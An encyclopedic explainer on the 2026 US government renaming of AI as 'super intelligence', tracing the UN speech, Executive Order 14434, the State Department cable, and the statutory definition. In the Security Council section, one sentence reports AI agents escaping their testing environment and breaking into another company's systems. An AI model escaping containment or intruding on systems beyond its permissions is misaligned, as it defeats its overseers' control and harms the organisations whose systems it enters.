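# The October 2026 State Department cable replacing "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence"

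## Background: State Department cables and the older meaning of "superintelligence"

In October 2026 the US State Department told its staff in an internal cable to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". *State Department orders ‘super intelligence’ wording across all official communications* (DiMolfetta and Heckman, 2026) reported on October 20 that the instruction covers emails, speeches, websites and official titles, but not legal language or historical records. The department was carrying out President Trump's Executive Order 14434 of September 29, 2026, which makes Super Intelligence (SI) the executive branch's name for everything that federal law defines as artificial intelligence.

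### What a cable is

A cable is a formal message between the State Department's headquarters in Washington and its posts abroad, which are embassies, consulates and missions to bodies such as the United Nations. The name comes from the telegraph, and the department's older rulebooks mostly use "telegram". Staff now write cables in Microsoft Outlook, through a messaging system the department introduced in 2009, according to the State Department Office of Inspector General's *Review of State Messaging and Archive Retrieval Toolset and Record Email* (2015). The same system handles what the State Department (2010) called working emails and record emails.

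The main difference between a cable and a working email is that a cable is an official record, which other officers can search for and retrieve later. The inspectors found that staff created only 61,156 record emails in 2011, out of more than a billion emails sent. *With Twitter and Email, Do We Still Need Cables?*, an essay in the Jerusalem Strategic Tribune, argues that drafters take more care over a cable than over an email, and that readers can treat a cable's views as the embassy's and not just one officer's.

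Cables are also common. Headquarters alone issued 177,562 of them in fiscal year 2007, about 490 a day, according to the State Department Office of Inspector General's *Review of Department of State Headquarters Cable Drafting and Distribution Process* (2008). Many officials can send one, but the rules in *How to Use Telegrams* (2007), a chapter of the State Department's correspondence handbook, require the drafter to obtain the agreement, or "clearance", of other offices with an interest in the text. An approving official then authorizes its release. At an embassy, the ambassador appoints the approving officials, and the communications staff keep a sample of each one's signature. In Washington, most bureaus have their own approving officers. Of the 29 bureaus and offices that the inspectors picked at random for the 2008 review, two approved no outgoing cables, and in one, only the Secretary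 of State approved them.

A message to every embassy and consulate uses the collective address "All Diplomatic and Consular Posts" (ALDAC). Under the 2007 rules, it needs clearance from the senior watch officer in the department's 24-hour Operations Center. If the Secretary personally authorizes a cable, the Executive Secretariat, which manages the flow of paper to the department's leaders, must clear it too.

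### Whom a cable binds

The department keeps its standing rules in the Foreign Affairs Manual and its handbooks, which apply to all department personnel worldwide. A cable carries less authority. Under *Directives* (1999), a chapter of the manual, an office could issue a new rule by cable only in an emergency and only after the staff who manage the manual had cleared it. The rule lapsed after 90 days unless those staff extended it, and the office was supposed to start moving it into the manual at once. In a 2007 notice, the department reminded officers that material outside the manual and handbooks generally has "no regulatory validity".

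Staff still cannot ignore a cable. The 1999 chapter concerns standing regulations, but much of what headquarters sends out is instructions from a superior, often applying a decision made elsewhere. The State Department (2017) used a cable this way for the travel ban of Trump's first term. After the Supreme Court partly lifted the injunctions against the ban, the department told every post that decides visa applications to begin enforcing the 90-day suspension of entry at 8:00 p.m. Washington time on June 29, 2017. It added that any changes, "due to litigation or other reasons", would follow in another cable. The suspension's legal force came from the executive order and the court's ruling, while the cable gave officers at every post the same written instructions on when and how to enforce it.

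What a post must do with a cable depends on how headquarters addressed it. The State Department's *Correspondence Handbook* divides addressees into "action" and "information". The department's *Telecommunications Handbook* defines an action addressee as the post or office to which the sender directs a cable for action. An information addressee receives the text for its knowledge and has no task to complete. *General Processing* (2023), the part of the department's manual on how it makes decisions, requires the office that holds the action to consult the other offices, overcome delays and follow up afterwards.

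The 2007 rules on cables reflect the same division. A cable to a whole region needs clearance from each regional bureau involved if it requires the posts to act, but only from the Operations Center if it doesn't. Drafters may use the "official informal" category for personal views and early information about policy, but not to give instructions or request action. When headquarters wants something done, it can label the message an "action request" and set out the task in a numbered paragraph.

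### The Times New Roman cable

In December 2025 the State Department sent an action request about its typeface, the *Return to Tradition* cable, and the full text is public. It begins "This is an Action Request" and refers the reader to its fourth paragraph. Lee (2025), in *Calibri is woke and Times New Roman is MAGA*, reported for the Associated Press that the cable went to all embassies and consulates on December 9. Lee attributes the wording to Secretary of State Marco Rubio, but the cable refers to Rubio in the third person, as the person who "has directed" the change.

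Under the fourth paragraph, all papers submitted to the Executive Secretariat for the department's leaders "must" use Times New Roman in 14-point type from December 10. Domestic bureaus and overseas posts "should" adopt the font for other requested papers, and offices "should" review their templates, guidance documents and work aids. Documents that the treaty office and the presidential appointments office prepare for the president's signature continue to use Courier New. The department did not ask anyone to reformat papers already on file.

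When the cable changed the department's font, the correspondence handbook still listed Calibri, which the department had adopted in 2023. The department told staff to disregard those references and promised to update them, so the cable took precedence over the handbook in the meantime.

The department gave two reasons for the change. It argued that serif typefaces, which have short lines at the ends of strokes, convey formality and suit the department's standing, and that Calibri clashed with the letterhead. It also argued that the 2023 switch to Calibri had not achieved its purpose. Under Rubio's predecessor, Antony Blinken, the department had adopted Calibri to make documents easier to read for people with disabilities. But the number of documents that staff had to rework for accessibility fell only from 1,193 in fiscal year 2022 to 1,192 in fiscal year 2024, while the cost of that work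 rose by $145,000, or nearly 20 percent.

These figures are weaker evidence than the department claimed. A count of reworked documents does not measure whether people found the remaining documents easier to read, and the department did not show that the font contributed to the higher cost. Lee's report describes the $145,000 as the cost of the switch, but in the cable it is the increase in the cost of reworking documents over the period.

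The department also wrote that the font standard "aligns with" the president's directive "One Voice for America's Foreign Relations", a February 2025 executive order that requires officials to carry out foreign policy under his direction. The order does not mention fonts. It served as support for Rubio's decision, which he could have made as Secretary without it. The October 2026 cable had a more direct basis in Executive Order 14434, which deals with wording itself.

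### Other controls on departmental language

By then the department had told staff, not always by cable, which words to avoid, which subjects to leave alone and which old statements to take down. In May 2025 the Executive Secretariat issued a new style guide, which Hammer (2025) described in the Semafor article *State Department restricts LGBT-related terms, others*. The guide bars the use of "gender" to refer to people, tells staff to avoid "they" and "them" as singular pronouns, and replaces "LGBTQI+" and similar abbreviations with "gay and lesbian". It also discourages words such as "equity", "bias" and "diversity" except in specific contexts, and flags "Global South" as a phrase that creates "unhelpful narratives" about development. Many parts of the department have more specific guides, but the Secretariat's guide sets the general tone for cables, memos and other official documents.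 Hammer reports no instruction to revise existing documents.

Two months later, in a cable of July 17, 2025, the department told diplomats at all posts not to comment on whether foreign elections were fair. Reuters obtained the cable, and The Standard of Hong Kong carried its report. Washington would issue no statements or social media posts about an election without a "clear and compelling" foreign policy interest. Any appropriate comment should be brief and focus on congratulating the winner. Normally only the Secretary or the department's spokesperson would speak, and other diplomats needed explicit approval from senior leaders. The department cited Trump's May 13 speech in Riyadh, in which he criticized Western countries for telling others how to govern themselves. The cable was therefore a recent precedent for turning a presidential speech into an instruction to every post within a few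 months. Its restrictions applied to future statements, and the Reuters account mentions no order to withdraw old ones.

Bond and Fowler (2026) reported for NPR, in *State Department will delete X posts from before Trump returned to office*, that in February 2026 the department was removing every post from before January 20, 2025 from its active official accounts on X. The removal covered embassies, ambassadors, bureaus and programs, and it included posts from Trump's first term. Dormant accounts already marked as archived were exempt. A department spokesperson said the aim was to limit confusion about US policy and "to speak with one voice", and that the department would preserve the posts as federal records law requires. But according to one employee, staff heard that anyone who wanted to see the older posts would have to file a Freedom of Information Act request.

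Orna Blum, a senior diplomat who had retired the year before, objected that the posts were often the only public record of whom the United States had engaged with, and when. An agency can preserve a record in its own archive and still make it much harder for the public to find. The October 2026 cable's exception for historical records therefore differs from the treatment of the X posts but is consistent with the typeface cable, which left old papers as they were.

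### Artificial intelligence and superintelligence

Artificial intelligence is the ability of computer systems to do things that would otherwise require human intelligence, such as recognizing speech, translating a text, planning a route or answering questions. People also use the term for the systems themselves and for the field that builds them. The term has never implied a particular level of ability. It covers both spam filters and models that can write software or prove theorems.

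Before September 2026, researchers used "superintelligence" to mean a very high level of ability. In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good described an "ultraintelligent machine" that could far surpass any human in every intellectual activity. He reasoned that because designing machines is itself an intellectual activity, such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. The philosopher Nick Bostrom made "superintelligence" the standard term with a 2014 book of that name. He defined it as any intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest.

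The definition requires a system to outperform people broadly and by a large margin. A chess program that beats every grandmaster is not a superintelligence, because it is superior in only one domain. A system that only equals capable people in every domain does not qualify either. Researchers usually call that artificial general intelligence, or AGI, and treat it as an earlier stage. Bostrom left open how a superintelligence might come about and distinguished several forms it could take. It might think much as a person does but far faster, consist of a great many smaller minds working together, or think with much higher quality than people do.

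In this usage, superintelligent machines would be a very small subset of artificial intelligence. Researchers mostly used the word for a possible future system, often when discussing whether people could keep control of it. Croxton (2026), in *'Super Intelligence'*, an explainer for Defense One, described Trump's new name as an attempt to rebrand AI with "an existing term of art". The government's name for the whole field now differs in writing from the researchers' name for its hypothetical upper end by little more than a space and two capital letters, and critics have complained that this is confusing.

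## The UN speech and the first instruction to diplomats, September 22–23, 2026

President Trump announced the new name on September 22, 2026, in his address to the UN General Assembly in New York. Later that day, an official in the State Department's International Organization Affairs bureau, which oversees the US missions to the United Nations, told staff by email to adopt it. Until Trump issued Executive Order 14434 a week later, the change was based on the speech and officials' instructions for following it.

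### What Trump told the General Assembly

Most of the speech was about other subjects. According to The Straits Times' *Trump at UN* (2026), Trump mainly defended the US-Israeli campaign against Iran and set out his foreign policy priorities, including the war in Ukraine, Venezuela and UN reform. Roll Call's *Factbase Transcripts*, a database of Trump's public remarks, lists the speech at 5,230 words and just under 38 minutes.

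Borenstein (2026) reported for the Associated Press (AP), in *Is it 'killer robots' or 'super intelligence'?*, that UN Secretary-General António Guterres opened the day's speeches by calling for "responsible pacing of AI" and more safeguards. Less than an hour later, Trump told the same audience that the United States "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme" to control artificial intelligence, then added that the technology was now "officially called super intelligence".

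Trump's reason for renaming the technology was that the word "artificial" "makes it sound fake and it is not fake". He called "super" the "much more accurate term" and said that US documents would use it from then on. *Trump wants to rebrand AI as "super intelligence"* (Walker, 2026), an Axios report published that afternoon, quotes him as adding that "hopefully the world's" documents would change too.

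In "artificial intelligence," "artificial" means made by people, just as artificial light is real light from a lamp. But the word can also mean fake, as in an artificial smile, and Trump was objecting to that sense. He may be right that some people hear it that way, though the passages AP and Axios quoted contain no evidence of this. His claim about accuracy is harder to defend, because "super" implies a high level of ability that many of the systems it now covers do not have.

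Walker noted that it was unclear whether Trump meant "superintelligence" in its older sense, and the White House did not immediately answer Axios's question about this. Trump seems to have meant the whole technology, because when he said in the same speech that "we will only encourage super intelligence", he was talking about the growth of an existing industry, which he expects to be bigger than the industrial revolution.

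For several days before the announcement, Trump had posted polls on Truth Social, his social media platform, asking his followers what to call the technology. "Superior intelligence" won at least one of them. According to Walker, the search for a name came amid protests over data centers, fears about jobs and warnings from researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI. Trump's advisers had warned him that public distrust of AI could hurt Republicans in the November midterm elections. Those pressures give him a political motive for choosing a more flattering name, which is compatible with his complaint that the old one sounds fake.

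Trump then dismissed warnings about AI by comparing them with warnings about the climate. He said the people who now predict that "AI is going to kill us all" had earlier predicted that global warming would kill everyone in 12 years. Borenstein traced the 12 years to a 2018 UN report, which estimated when warming would pass 1.5 degrees Celsius and did not say that everyone would die. Trump also mocked the change from "global warming" to "climate change" as a relabeling by people whose forecasts had failed.

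The speech did not settle the spelling, because "super intelligence" and "superintelligence" sound the same. AP printed both in Borenstein's article, using the single word where Trump said that every major technology brings challenges and this one "is no exception". Roll Call's index of the speech also uses one word. Trump still said "AI" in places.

The leaders who spoke after Trump that day still said "artificial intelligence", according to Borenstein. Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, called artificial intelligence the most consequential technology in human history. AI came up in 128 of the 194 statements in that year's general debate, while only five delegations had mentioned it four years earlier, according to *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), a review by New York University's Center on International Cooperation.

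### The Drager email

Shortly after the speech, Michael Drager, a deputy assistant secretary of state in the International Organization Affairs bureau, sent an email titled "Change in Nomenclature AI to SI". AP obtained the email the next day and published extracts that afternoon in a report by Matthew Lee, which ABC News ran as *US diplomats told to use term 'super intelligence' not 'artificial intelligence'* (2026). AP did not say who provided the email.

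Drager cited the president's remarks at the General Assembly and asked staff to "change all references" to artificial intelligence "in our documents and positions". He also said the bureau would use "SI" in "all remarks, positions and press elements moving forward". Positions are the lines US delegates take in negotiations and votes, and press elements are prepared material for journalists. Together, these instructions cover nearly everything a US mission presents to other governments or the public, as well as the bureau's own paperwork.

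In the passages that AP and Axios quoted, Trump used only the full name. Drager's email is the earliest known State Department text to shorten "super intelligence" to "SI". The short form matters in practice because officials write "AI" far more often than "artificial intelligence".

The instruction to write "SI" applied to one bureau, which oversees the US missions to all UN and other multilateral agencies, including those in New York and Geneva. Embassies to individual countries report to the department's regional bureaus. On September 23, AP could not establish whether any other State Department bureau had issued or would issue a similar instruction, or whether other agencies had done so.

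A few days before the speech, Trump had called for a new government body named the "AI Force". Lee pointed out that a general order to change the terminology would probably make it the "SI Force".

### What authority the email had

Drager sent his message as an ordinary email, which was quicker because it did not need the clearances a cable requires. But it could bind only the people who worked under Drager and his superiors in the bureau. The Foreign Affairs Manual did not change.

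Within the bureau, the email was still an instruction from a senior official, and staff had good reason to follow it. A supervisor can normally decide how staff word their work, and the president had publicly said what he wanted. A president can tell executive branch officials how to write their documents without signing an order. Neither the speech nor the email could change the definition of artificial intelligence that Congress had enacted.

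Because Trump gave the instruction in a speech, officials had only what they had heard and what reporters had transcribed. An executive order would have had a number and a fixed text, published in the Federal Register. The transcriptions of the speech differ slightly. AP quotes Trump as saying "from the point forward", while Axios has "From this point forward". The meaning was clear, but Trump had not said which documents he meant, who would change them, by when, or what should happen to laws, treaties and old records that contain the old name.

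Drager turned this into a rule for his staff without filling most of those gaps. The two sentences AP quoted contain no exceptions, although the rest of the email may have had some. Read literally, "all references" would include quotations from other governments, titles of UN resolutions and names of US laws, where a substitution would make the text wrong. "Our documents" could mean drafts in progress or everything already on file. "Moving forward" suggests he meant future work, but it appears only in the sentence about using "SI". The October cable later dealt with part of this problem by including exceptions, which DiMolfetta and Heckman reported.

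The gaps may be due to haste. The July 2025 cable on foreign elections came two months after Trump's Riyadh speech, but Drager acted within hours. His bureau had a reason to hurry, because the United States was due to speak about AI in the Security Council the next day.

### The Security Council meeting of September 23

France, which held the Council's presidency that month, had convened the meeting. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) gives its theme as "Artificial Intelligence and International Security". The Center on International Cooperation noted that the Council had not previously held a meeting specifically about safety risks from increasingly capable AI, including the possibility that people lose control of it. Two months earlier, AI agents built by OpenAI had escaped their testing environment and broken into the systems of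 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

Four outside speakers briefed the Council: the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, and the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face. All four used the term "AI". Anthropic's Dario Amodei warned that, if managed poorly, AI "could be a risk to humanity as a whole" (Reuters, *AI Leaders Warn UN of Security Risks as Systems Grow More Powerful*, 2026). Sam Altman of OpenAI called for common international standards for measuring what advanced systems can do and how dangerous they are.

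Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser and director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, spoke for the United States. He argued that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" and that each country should make its own laws on the technology. He also said that rapid progress at the frontier was no reason to pause, according to a Chinese-language Xinhua report, *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (尚 and 谭, 2026).

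Press reports indicate that Kratsios used the new name. AP reported that US representatives used "the SI term" at the meeting, but did not quote an example. *ABD'li yetkili, "süper yapay zekaya" yönelik küresel kontrol mekanizmasına karşı olduklarını belirtti*, from Turkey's state news agency, Anadolu Ajansı, quotes Kratsios as saying that the United States completely rejects any attempt to create a globalist system to control "süper zeka" ("super intelligence"). This is almost exactly Trump's sentence from the day before, with the new name where Trump had first said "artificial intelligence". A Turkish translation cannot prove which English words Kratsios used, or whether he used them throughout, but together with AP's report it makes at least some use of the new term very likely.

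Kratsios's statement is weaker evidence that Drager's email worked. He works for the White House, not the State Department, and did not need an email from a deputy assistant secretary to repeat the president's words. The US Mission to the UN is a better test because it belongs to Drager's bureau. The mission published the statement on its website, and the Center on International Cooperation linked to it in its October 8 review. The page's web address still contained the words "artificial intelligence and international security".

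The old name remained there as part of the meeting's title, which the United States had not chosen. A literal reading of "all references" would have required the mission to change the title, but anyone looking for the meeting in UN records would then have had the wrong name. Keeping the title was sensible, though the quoted part of the email contained no exception that staff could rely on.

The new term was also especially easy to misunderstand at this meeting, where several speakers had come to discuss systems that might escape human control. A delegate who knew how researchers used the term could take a rejection of attempts to control "super intelligence" as a refusal to restrain superintelligent machines, when the administration opposed global regulation of AI in general. Anadolu's own headline, for example, used "süper yapay zeka", or "super artificial intelligence", which restored the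 word that Trump had wanted to remove.

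## Executive Order 14434: what it requires and what it leaves unchanged

On September 29, 2026, a week after the UN speech, Trump put the new name into an executive order. The White House posted the text that day as *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (2026), and the Federal Register, the government's daily journal, published it on October 2 (91 FR 63129). The order specifies which words executive branch officials are to use, gives the president's science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition, and leaves existing law unchanged.

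Compton (2026) reported in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* that Trump signed the order after a White House summit with technology executives, who also signed a separate accord. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*, described two pages that Trump posted online, with the order's title as their subtitle and the signatures of Trump and six technology leaders, including Google's Sundar Pichai and Nvidia's Jensen Huang. These pages fit Compton's account of a separate accord better than Stanciuc's description of them as part of the order, because only the president signs an executive order. The order does not require any company to change its vocabulary.

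### The stated reasons

At the UN, Trump had objected that "artificial" sounds fake. The White House gave a different reason in *President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence* (2026), the fact sheet it issued with the order. According to Stanciuc, the White House objected there that the old name implies tools that merely copy human thinking.

This reason has some basis in the term's history. The computer scientist John McCarthy and three co-authors used "artificial intelligence" in a 1955 proposal for a research workshop at Dartmouth College, where they conjectured that people could describe every feature of intelligence so precisely that a machine could "simulate" it. But much of the field has never depended on imitation. A route planner, for example, finds the shortest path by comparing distances, not by reasoning as a driver would. Even if the complaint about "artificial"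 is right, it does not support "super", because "machine intelligence" would avoid the same problem without implying anything about how capable the machines are.

The other support for the name was a poll Trump ran on Truth Social after the speech. He asked his followers to choose between "super intelligence" and "superior intelligence", and 65 percent of more than 50,000 votes went to "super". Stanciuc noted that the order cites no other consultation. The voters were Trump followers who chose to take part, and the poll had no option to keep "artificial intelligence".

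### Which documents must change

The order uses the word "shall" to instruct officials to use the new name in covered documents. Compton's article understates this by calling the name the government's "preferred term".

Executive Order 14434 covers official correspondence, public communications, websites, reports, policy documents and other non-statutory materials, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *Executive Order Rebrands AI as "Super Intelligence"* (2026). "Non-statutory" makes this list very broad, since almost nothing an agency writes is a statute. Wiley Rein expected the new term to spread to guidance and to solicitations, which invite companies to bid for contracts.

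The order applies to agencies "to the maximum extent permitted by law". Presidents often include this phrase, which means officials must follow the instruction unless a law requires otherwise. For example, Congress told the director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy to set up an office "to be known as" the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Office. The director can call the office's subject Super Intelligence in a speech but cannot rename the office.

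Stanciuc took the phrase as an admission that the order may not reach very far, which seems too strong. Few laws dictate the wording of press releases, web pages or letters, where the public mostly sees the government's vocabulary. The limit matters much more for official names, legal notices and forms whose wording comes from a statute.

Agencies have no deadline to finish switching. Inside the Suits' *The government stops saying AI* (2026), which tracks what happened after the order, argues that a government page still using "AI" therefore "has broken nothing". This is right for a page that was already online, but less convincing for a new press release. The order took effect when Trump signed it, so an official who wrote "AI" in a covered document the next day had no grace period.

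Websites are harder to classify because the order covers them but does not require agencies to change documents they have already issued. A 2024 report posted as a PDF is clearly an old document, but an agency may still edit its 2024 page on AI policy every month. The most natural reading is that the agency should use the new name when it next revises the page. By contrast, the State Department's December 2025 typeface cable gave staff one day's notice and specified which papers had to comply.

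Enforcement is mostly internal, and an official who keeps using the old name is more likely to be corrected by a supervisor than taken to court. Presidents usually add a clause to their orders denying outsiders any right to sue over them, and it is hard to see how someone could show an injury from reading "AI" on a government website.

### What stays the same

The wording of existing statutes, regulations, contracts, grants and other documents stays the same unless someone with the power to change it does so separately. Wiley Rein also lists earlier presidential actions and technical documents among the texts the order does not immediately change.

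The reasons differ from one kind of document to another:

- **Statutes:** only Congress can amend them, with the president's signature or over a veto.
- **Regulations:** an agency normally has to publish a proposed change and consider public comments before it amends a rule, although it can sometimes skip this for a purely technical correction.
- **Contracts and grants:** these are agreements with someone outside the government. Changing a defined term on one side could start an argument about whether the obligations had changed too.
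- **Documents already issued:** older orders, plans and reports keep their titles, so that people can still find and cite them.

The last group includes White House documents. For example, the order does not require the White House to retitle its June fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026).

The fact sheet for the September order was less consistent. Inside the Suits found that it refers to a "National Super Intelligence Policy Framework" from March 2026, six months before the government adopted the name, and to the Biden administration's "SI policies", but keeps the original title of "America's AI Action Plan". The order did not require the White House to rename the March framework, and anyone searching for the new title would have trouble finding the original. Calling Biden's policies "SI policies" is less of a problem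 because it is a description in a new document, though it could suggest that Biden's officials used the term.

The order protects existing rules, but new ones are a harder case because an agency writing a rule in 2027 would be producing new text under an old statute. The agency could use "Super Intelligence" and define it by reference to the statute, or keep the statute's wording to avoid doubt. Keeping the statute's wording is safer when the rule imposes penalties, because companies need to know exactly which systems the rule covers.

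### Refusing to acknowledge the old term

The order goes beyond replacing one name with another. Inside the Suits quotes a clause under which the executive branch "will not acknowledge the usage of" the old terms "in any applicable setting". This could mean only that officials must not write "AI" in documents the order covers, or it could also mean that they must disregard the term when other people use it. Stanciuc described the clause in the broader way, writing that the government will no longer "even recognize the old words" where the rule applies.

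The broader reading conflicts with laws that an executive order cannot override. Under the Freedom of Information Act, an agency must look for records that a request reasonably describes, and "emails about artificial intelligence" meets that standard. When an agency proposes a regulation, it must consider relevant public comments, including those that use "AI" throughout. An official who ignored a request or comment because of its vocabulary would break the law. The phrase "any applicable setting" also suggests a narrower meaning, since it limits the refusal to places where the order applies.

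Even the narrower reading must allow exceptions. Federal AI programs rest on statutes that contain "artificial intelligence" in their titles and operative text, and agencies have to cite those statutes to explain their work and their authority to spend money on it. An official who substitutes "Super Intelligence" when quoting one misquotes the law. The order itself uses the old term, because Trump had to name it to replace it and relied on its legal definition to define the new one.

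Officials can use the new name in their own sentences and keep the old one in quotations, citations and legal names. A grant notice might offer money for research on Super Intelligence, "as 15 U.S.C. 9401(3) defines 'artificial intelligence'". This wording is clumsy but accurate, and it attributes the old term to the statute rather than the agency. The State Department's October cable similarly preserved legal language, DiMolfetta and Heckman reported.

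The order leaves people outside the government with two terms for the same systems. In *AI by any other name?*, an analysis for privacy and AI governance professionals, Dickey (2026) warned that organizations would see "SI" in agency documents while state laws, contracts and supplier questionnaires still used "AI". Dickey advised them to keep track of where the two terms mean the same thing rather than replace every reference. For example, if an agency asks a software company whether its product contains SI, lawyers who know the researchers' meaning of superintelligence but not the order might answer no, even though the product plainly contains AI.

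### The legal definition of Super Intelligence

The order defines Super Intelligence by referring to 15 U.S.C. 9401(3), a provision of the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act, which became law on January 1, 2021. That provision's first sentence defines artificial intelligence as a "machine-based system" that can work toward "human-defined objectives" by predicting, recommending or deciding things in a way that affects "real or virtual environments".

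The second sentence describes how such systems work. They use "machine and human-based inputs" to do the following:

- (A) "perceive real and virtual environments";
- (B) "abstract such perceptions into models through analysis in an automated manner"; and
- (C) "use model inference to formulate options for information or action".

A model in (B) is a simplified representation of whatever the system has observed, such as a table of probabilities or the numerical weights in a neural network. Inference in (C) means applying that model to a new case. Congress took the first sentence almost word for word from the AI principles that the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy democracies, adopted in 2019 with US support.

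Trump had used the same definition before, under the name "artificial intelligence." *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), his order of January 23, 2025, which led to the AI Action Plan, also takes the term's meaning from section 9401(3). The order's definition clause is reproduced in CounselStack's *15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119*, an online copy of this part of the US Code. The two orders therefore give different names to the same systems. Wiley Rein likewise concluded that the September order changes the terminology but not the range of technologies that federal law covers.

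A 2018 defense act has a longer definition of AI than Section 9401(3). It includes systems that perform tasks in unpredictable circumstances without significant human oversight, or that learn from experience. Most modern AI systems would meet both definitions. But the borrowed definition of SI may differ from the 2018 act's in places, so an agency that works under that act should state which definition it is using.

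### An ordinary spam filter as Super Intelligence

Neither sentence of the definition requires a system to be particularly capable. An email spam filter of a kind common in the early 2000s would meet it.

The filter learns from messages that people have already sorted. Suppose it has 1,000 spam messages and 1,000 legitimate ones. "Winner" appears in 50 of the spam messages and 2 of the legitimate ones, so it is 25 times as common in spam. "Invoice" appears in 20 spam messages and 40 legitimate ones, so it is half as common in spam.

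A new message contains both words. If the filter starts from even odds and treats the two words as independent evidence, it multiplies the ratios: 25 × 0.5 = 12.5. The odds of spam are then 12.5 to 1, a probability of 12.5 ÷ 13.5, or about 93 percent. If the developer has set the threshold at 90 percent, the filter moves the message to the junk folder.

| Element of the definition | How the spam filter meets it |
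|---|---|
| Machine-based system | It is software running on a mail server. |
| Human-defined objectives | Its developers want it to keep junk out of the inbox and let other mail through. |
| Predictions, recommendations or decisions | It gives the message a 93 percent chance of being spam and decides where to put it. |
| Influence on a real or virtual environment | It changes what appears in the user's inbox. |
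| Machine and human-based inputs | It uses the text that mail servers deliver and the labels that people have given to earlier messages. |
| Perceiving environments | It reads the words in each incoming message. |
| Abstracting perceptions into models automatically | It turns thousands of messages into a table of word frequencies. |
| Using inference to formulate options | It applies the table to a new message to choose between the inbox and the junk folder. |

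The filter in the sixth row perceives only email, but the more sensible reading of the statute is that perceiving either real or virtual environments is enough. A strict reader could object that the statute refers to perceiving "real and virtual environments". However, the definition's first sentence uses "real or virtual", and requiring both would also exclude a chatbot that handles only text, which would be a very odd result for a law about AI.

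The definition probably excludes a rule that a user writes by hand, such as "delete everything from this address", at least if every system has to meet the second sentence as well as the first. Such a rule makes a decision but does not build a model from data. The spam filter is covered because it works out the word frequencies automatically.

Under the order, the filter is called Super Intelligence. No researcher would call it superintelligent, since it can only sort mail. It does not understand the messages, and a person who glanced at the 93 percent case might see at once that it was a real invoice from a company called Winner. The same official name covers this filter and the most capable models in the world, so "SI" in a government document does not indicate how powerful a system is.

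An agency's announcement that it uses Super Intelligence to sort its mail can now be legally correct and still mislead most people.

### The Gulf of America and the Department of War

Trump had issued renaming orders before, and two from 2025 help show what he could do alone. In Executive Order 14172 of January 20, 2025, he told the Secretary of the Interior to rename the Gulf of Mexico the Gulf of America within 30 days. The order formally covered the US continental shelf area, from the coasts of five states to the maritime boundaries with Mexico and Cuba.

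Trump could rename the gulf without a new law because Congress had, in 1947, given the Secretary of the Interior and the Board on Geographic Names the job of standardizing place names for federal use. The Secretary could therefore change the government's official database of names, and federal maps could follow. A later administration can change names adopted this way. The Obama administration used the same authority in 2015 to rename Mount McKinley as Denali, and Trump reversed that decision in the same order that renamed the gulf.

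The power also applies only to federal usage. Mexico, map publishers and the press could keep using the old name, and it remained in existing statutes such as the Gulf of Mexico Energy Security Act of 2006. In May 2025 the U.S. House passed a bill to put "Gulf of America" into federal law, which would give the name a firmer basis than an executive order.

The Department of War was a harder case because Congress had named the Department of Defense in 1949. In Executive Order 14347 of September 5, 2025, Trump authorized "Department of War" as a secondary title for correspondence, public communications, ceremonies and non-statutory documents. Statutory references to the Department of Defense would "remain controlling" until a law changed them. Trump also gave the secretary 60 days to recommend the steps, including legislation, needed to make the change permanent.

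The Super Intelligence order follows this model closely. It also focuses on non-statutory documents, defers to existing statutes and sets a 60-day deadline for proposals. The orders differ mainly in how they treat the old name. The 2025 order allowed officials to use "Department of War" alongside the legal name, which remained valid, and required other agencies to "recognize and accommodate" the secondary title. In 2026 Trump directed agencies to replace the old name with the new one and not to acknowledge the old one where the order applies.

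That instruction to employees is stricter, but it gives the new name no more legal force. A president can direct how the executive branch writes its own letters and web pages, and can rename a place when Congress has given officials that job. Replacing "artificial intelligence" in the US Code takes an act of Congress, as does replacing "Department of Defense".

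## The State Department cable reported on October 20, 2026

Three weeks after Trump signed the order, the public learned that a State Department cable had extended the new name to the whole department. Nextgov/FCW, which covers federal technology, published the article by DiMolfetta and Heckman on October 20. Minutes later, its sister publication Defense One posted the same article as *State Department orders staff to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (2026), so the two versions do not independently confirm each other.

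The cable covers all official communications, including emails, speeches, websites and official titles, but exempts legal language and historical records. Defense One's summary lists the four kinds of text but leaves out both exceptions. Someone who read only that summary could conclude that diplomats now had to change the wording of laws they quote.

### What remains unknown about the cable

The full text of the December 2025 typeface cable is public. For this cable, the headline and summary of DiMolfetta and Heckman's article do not specify when the department sent it, who signed it, which offices received it, when staff had to comply or how the department worded the exceptions. They also contain no comment from the department, so they do not show whether it confirmed or explained the cable.

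The cable carries out an order of September 29, and reporters had a copy by October 20, so the State Department sent it between those dates. Goudsward (2026), in *US Justice Dept tells staff to call AI ‘super intelligence’*, reported for Reuters that Justice Department employees received a similar memo on October 6, one week after the order.

By convention, a cable from Washington ends with the Secretary of State's surname, whoever drafted and approved it, so a copy ending in "RUBIO" would not show that Rubio had chosen the wording or even read it. The clearance list would be more useful because it would show whether the department's lawyers and records staff had agreed to the exceptions.

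It is unclear from the headline and summary who received the cable, or whether the department marked it as an action request. "All official communications" describes only the texts the cable covers. The department may have sent the cable to every embassy and consulate, as it did with the typeface cable, which also set rules for offices in Washington. It may also have told domestic staff separately.

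The order set no date for finishing the switch, and the cable may not have set one either, so it is hard to say when an old page or title became a violation.

The two exceptions are known only by short labels, and the scope of both is unclear. "Legal language" should certainly include a quotation from an act of Congress. It could also include treaties, contracts, visa regulations and some diplomatic notes, which are formal letters between governments. Diplomatic notes are official correspondence, but two governments can make a binding agreement by exchanging them. A drafter would need to know whether the exception covers the terms of such an agreement or only language that a legislature has enacted.

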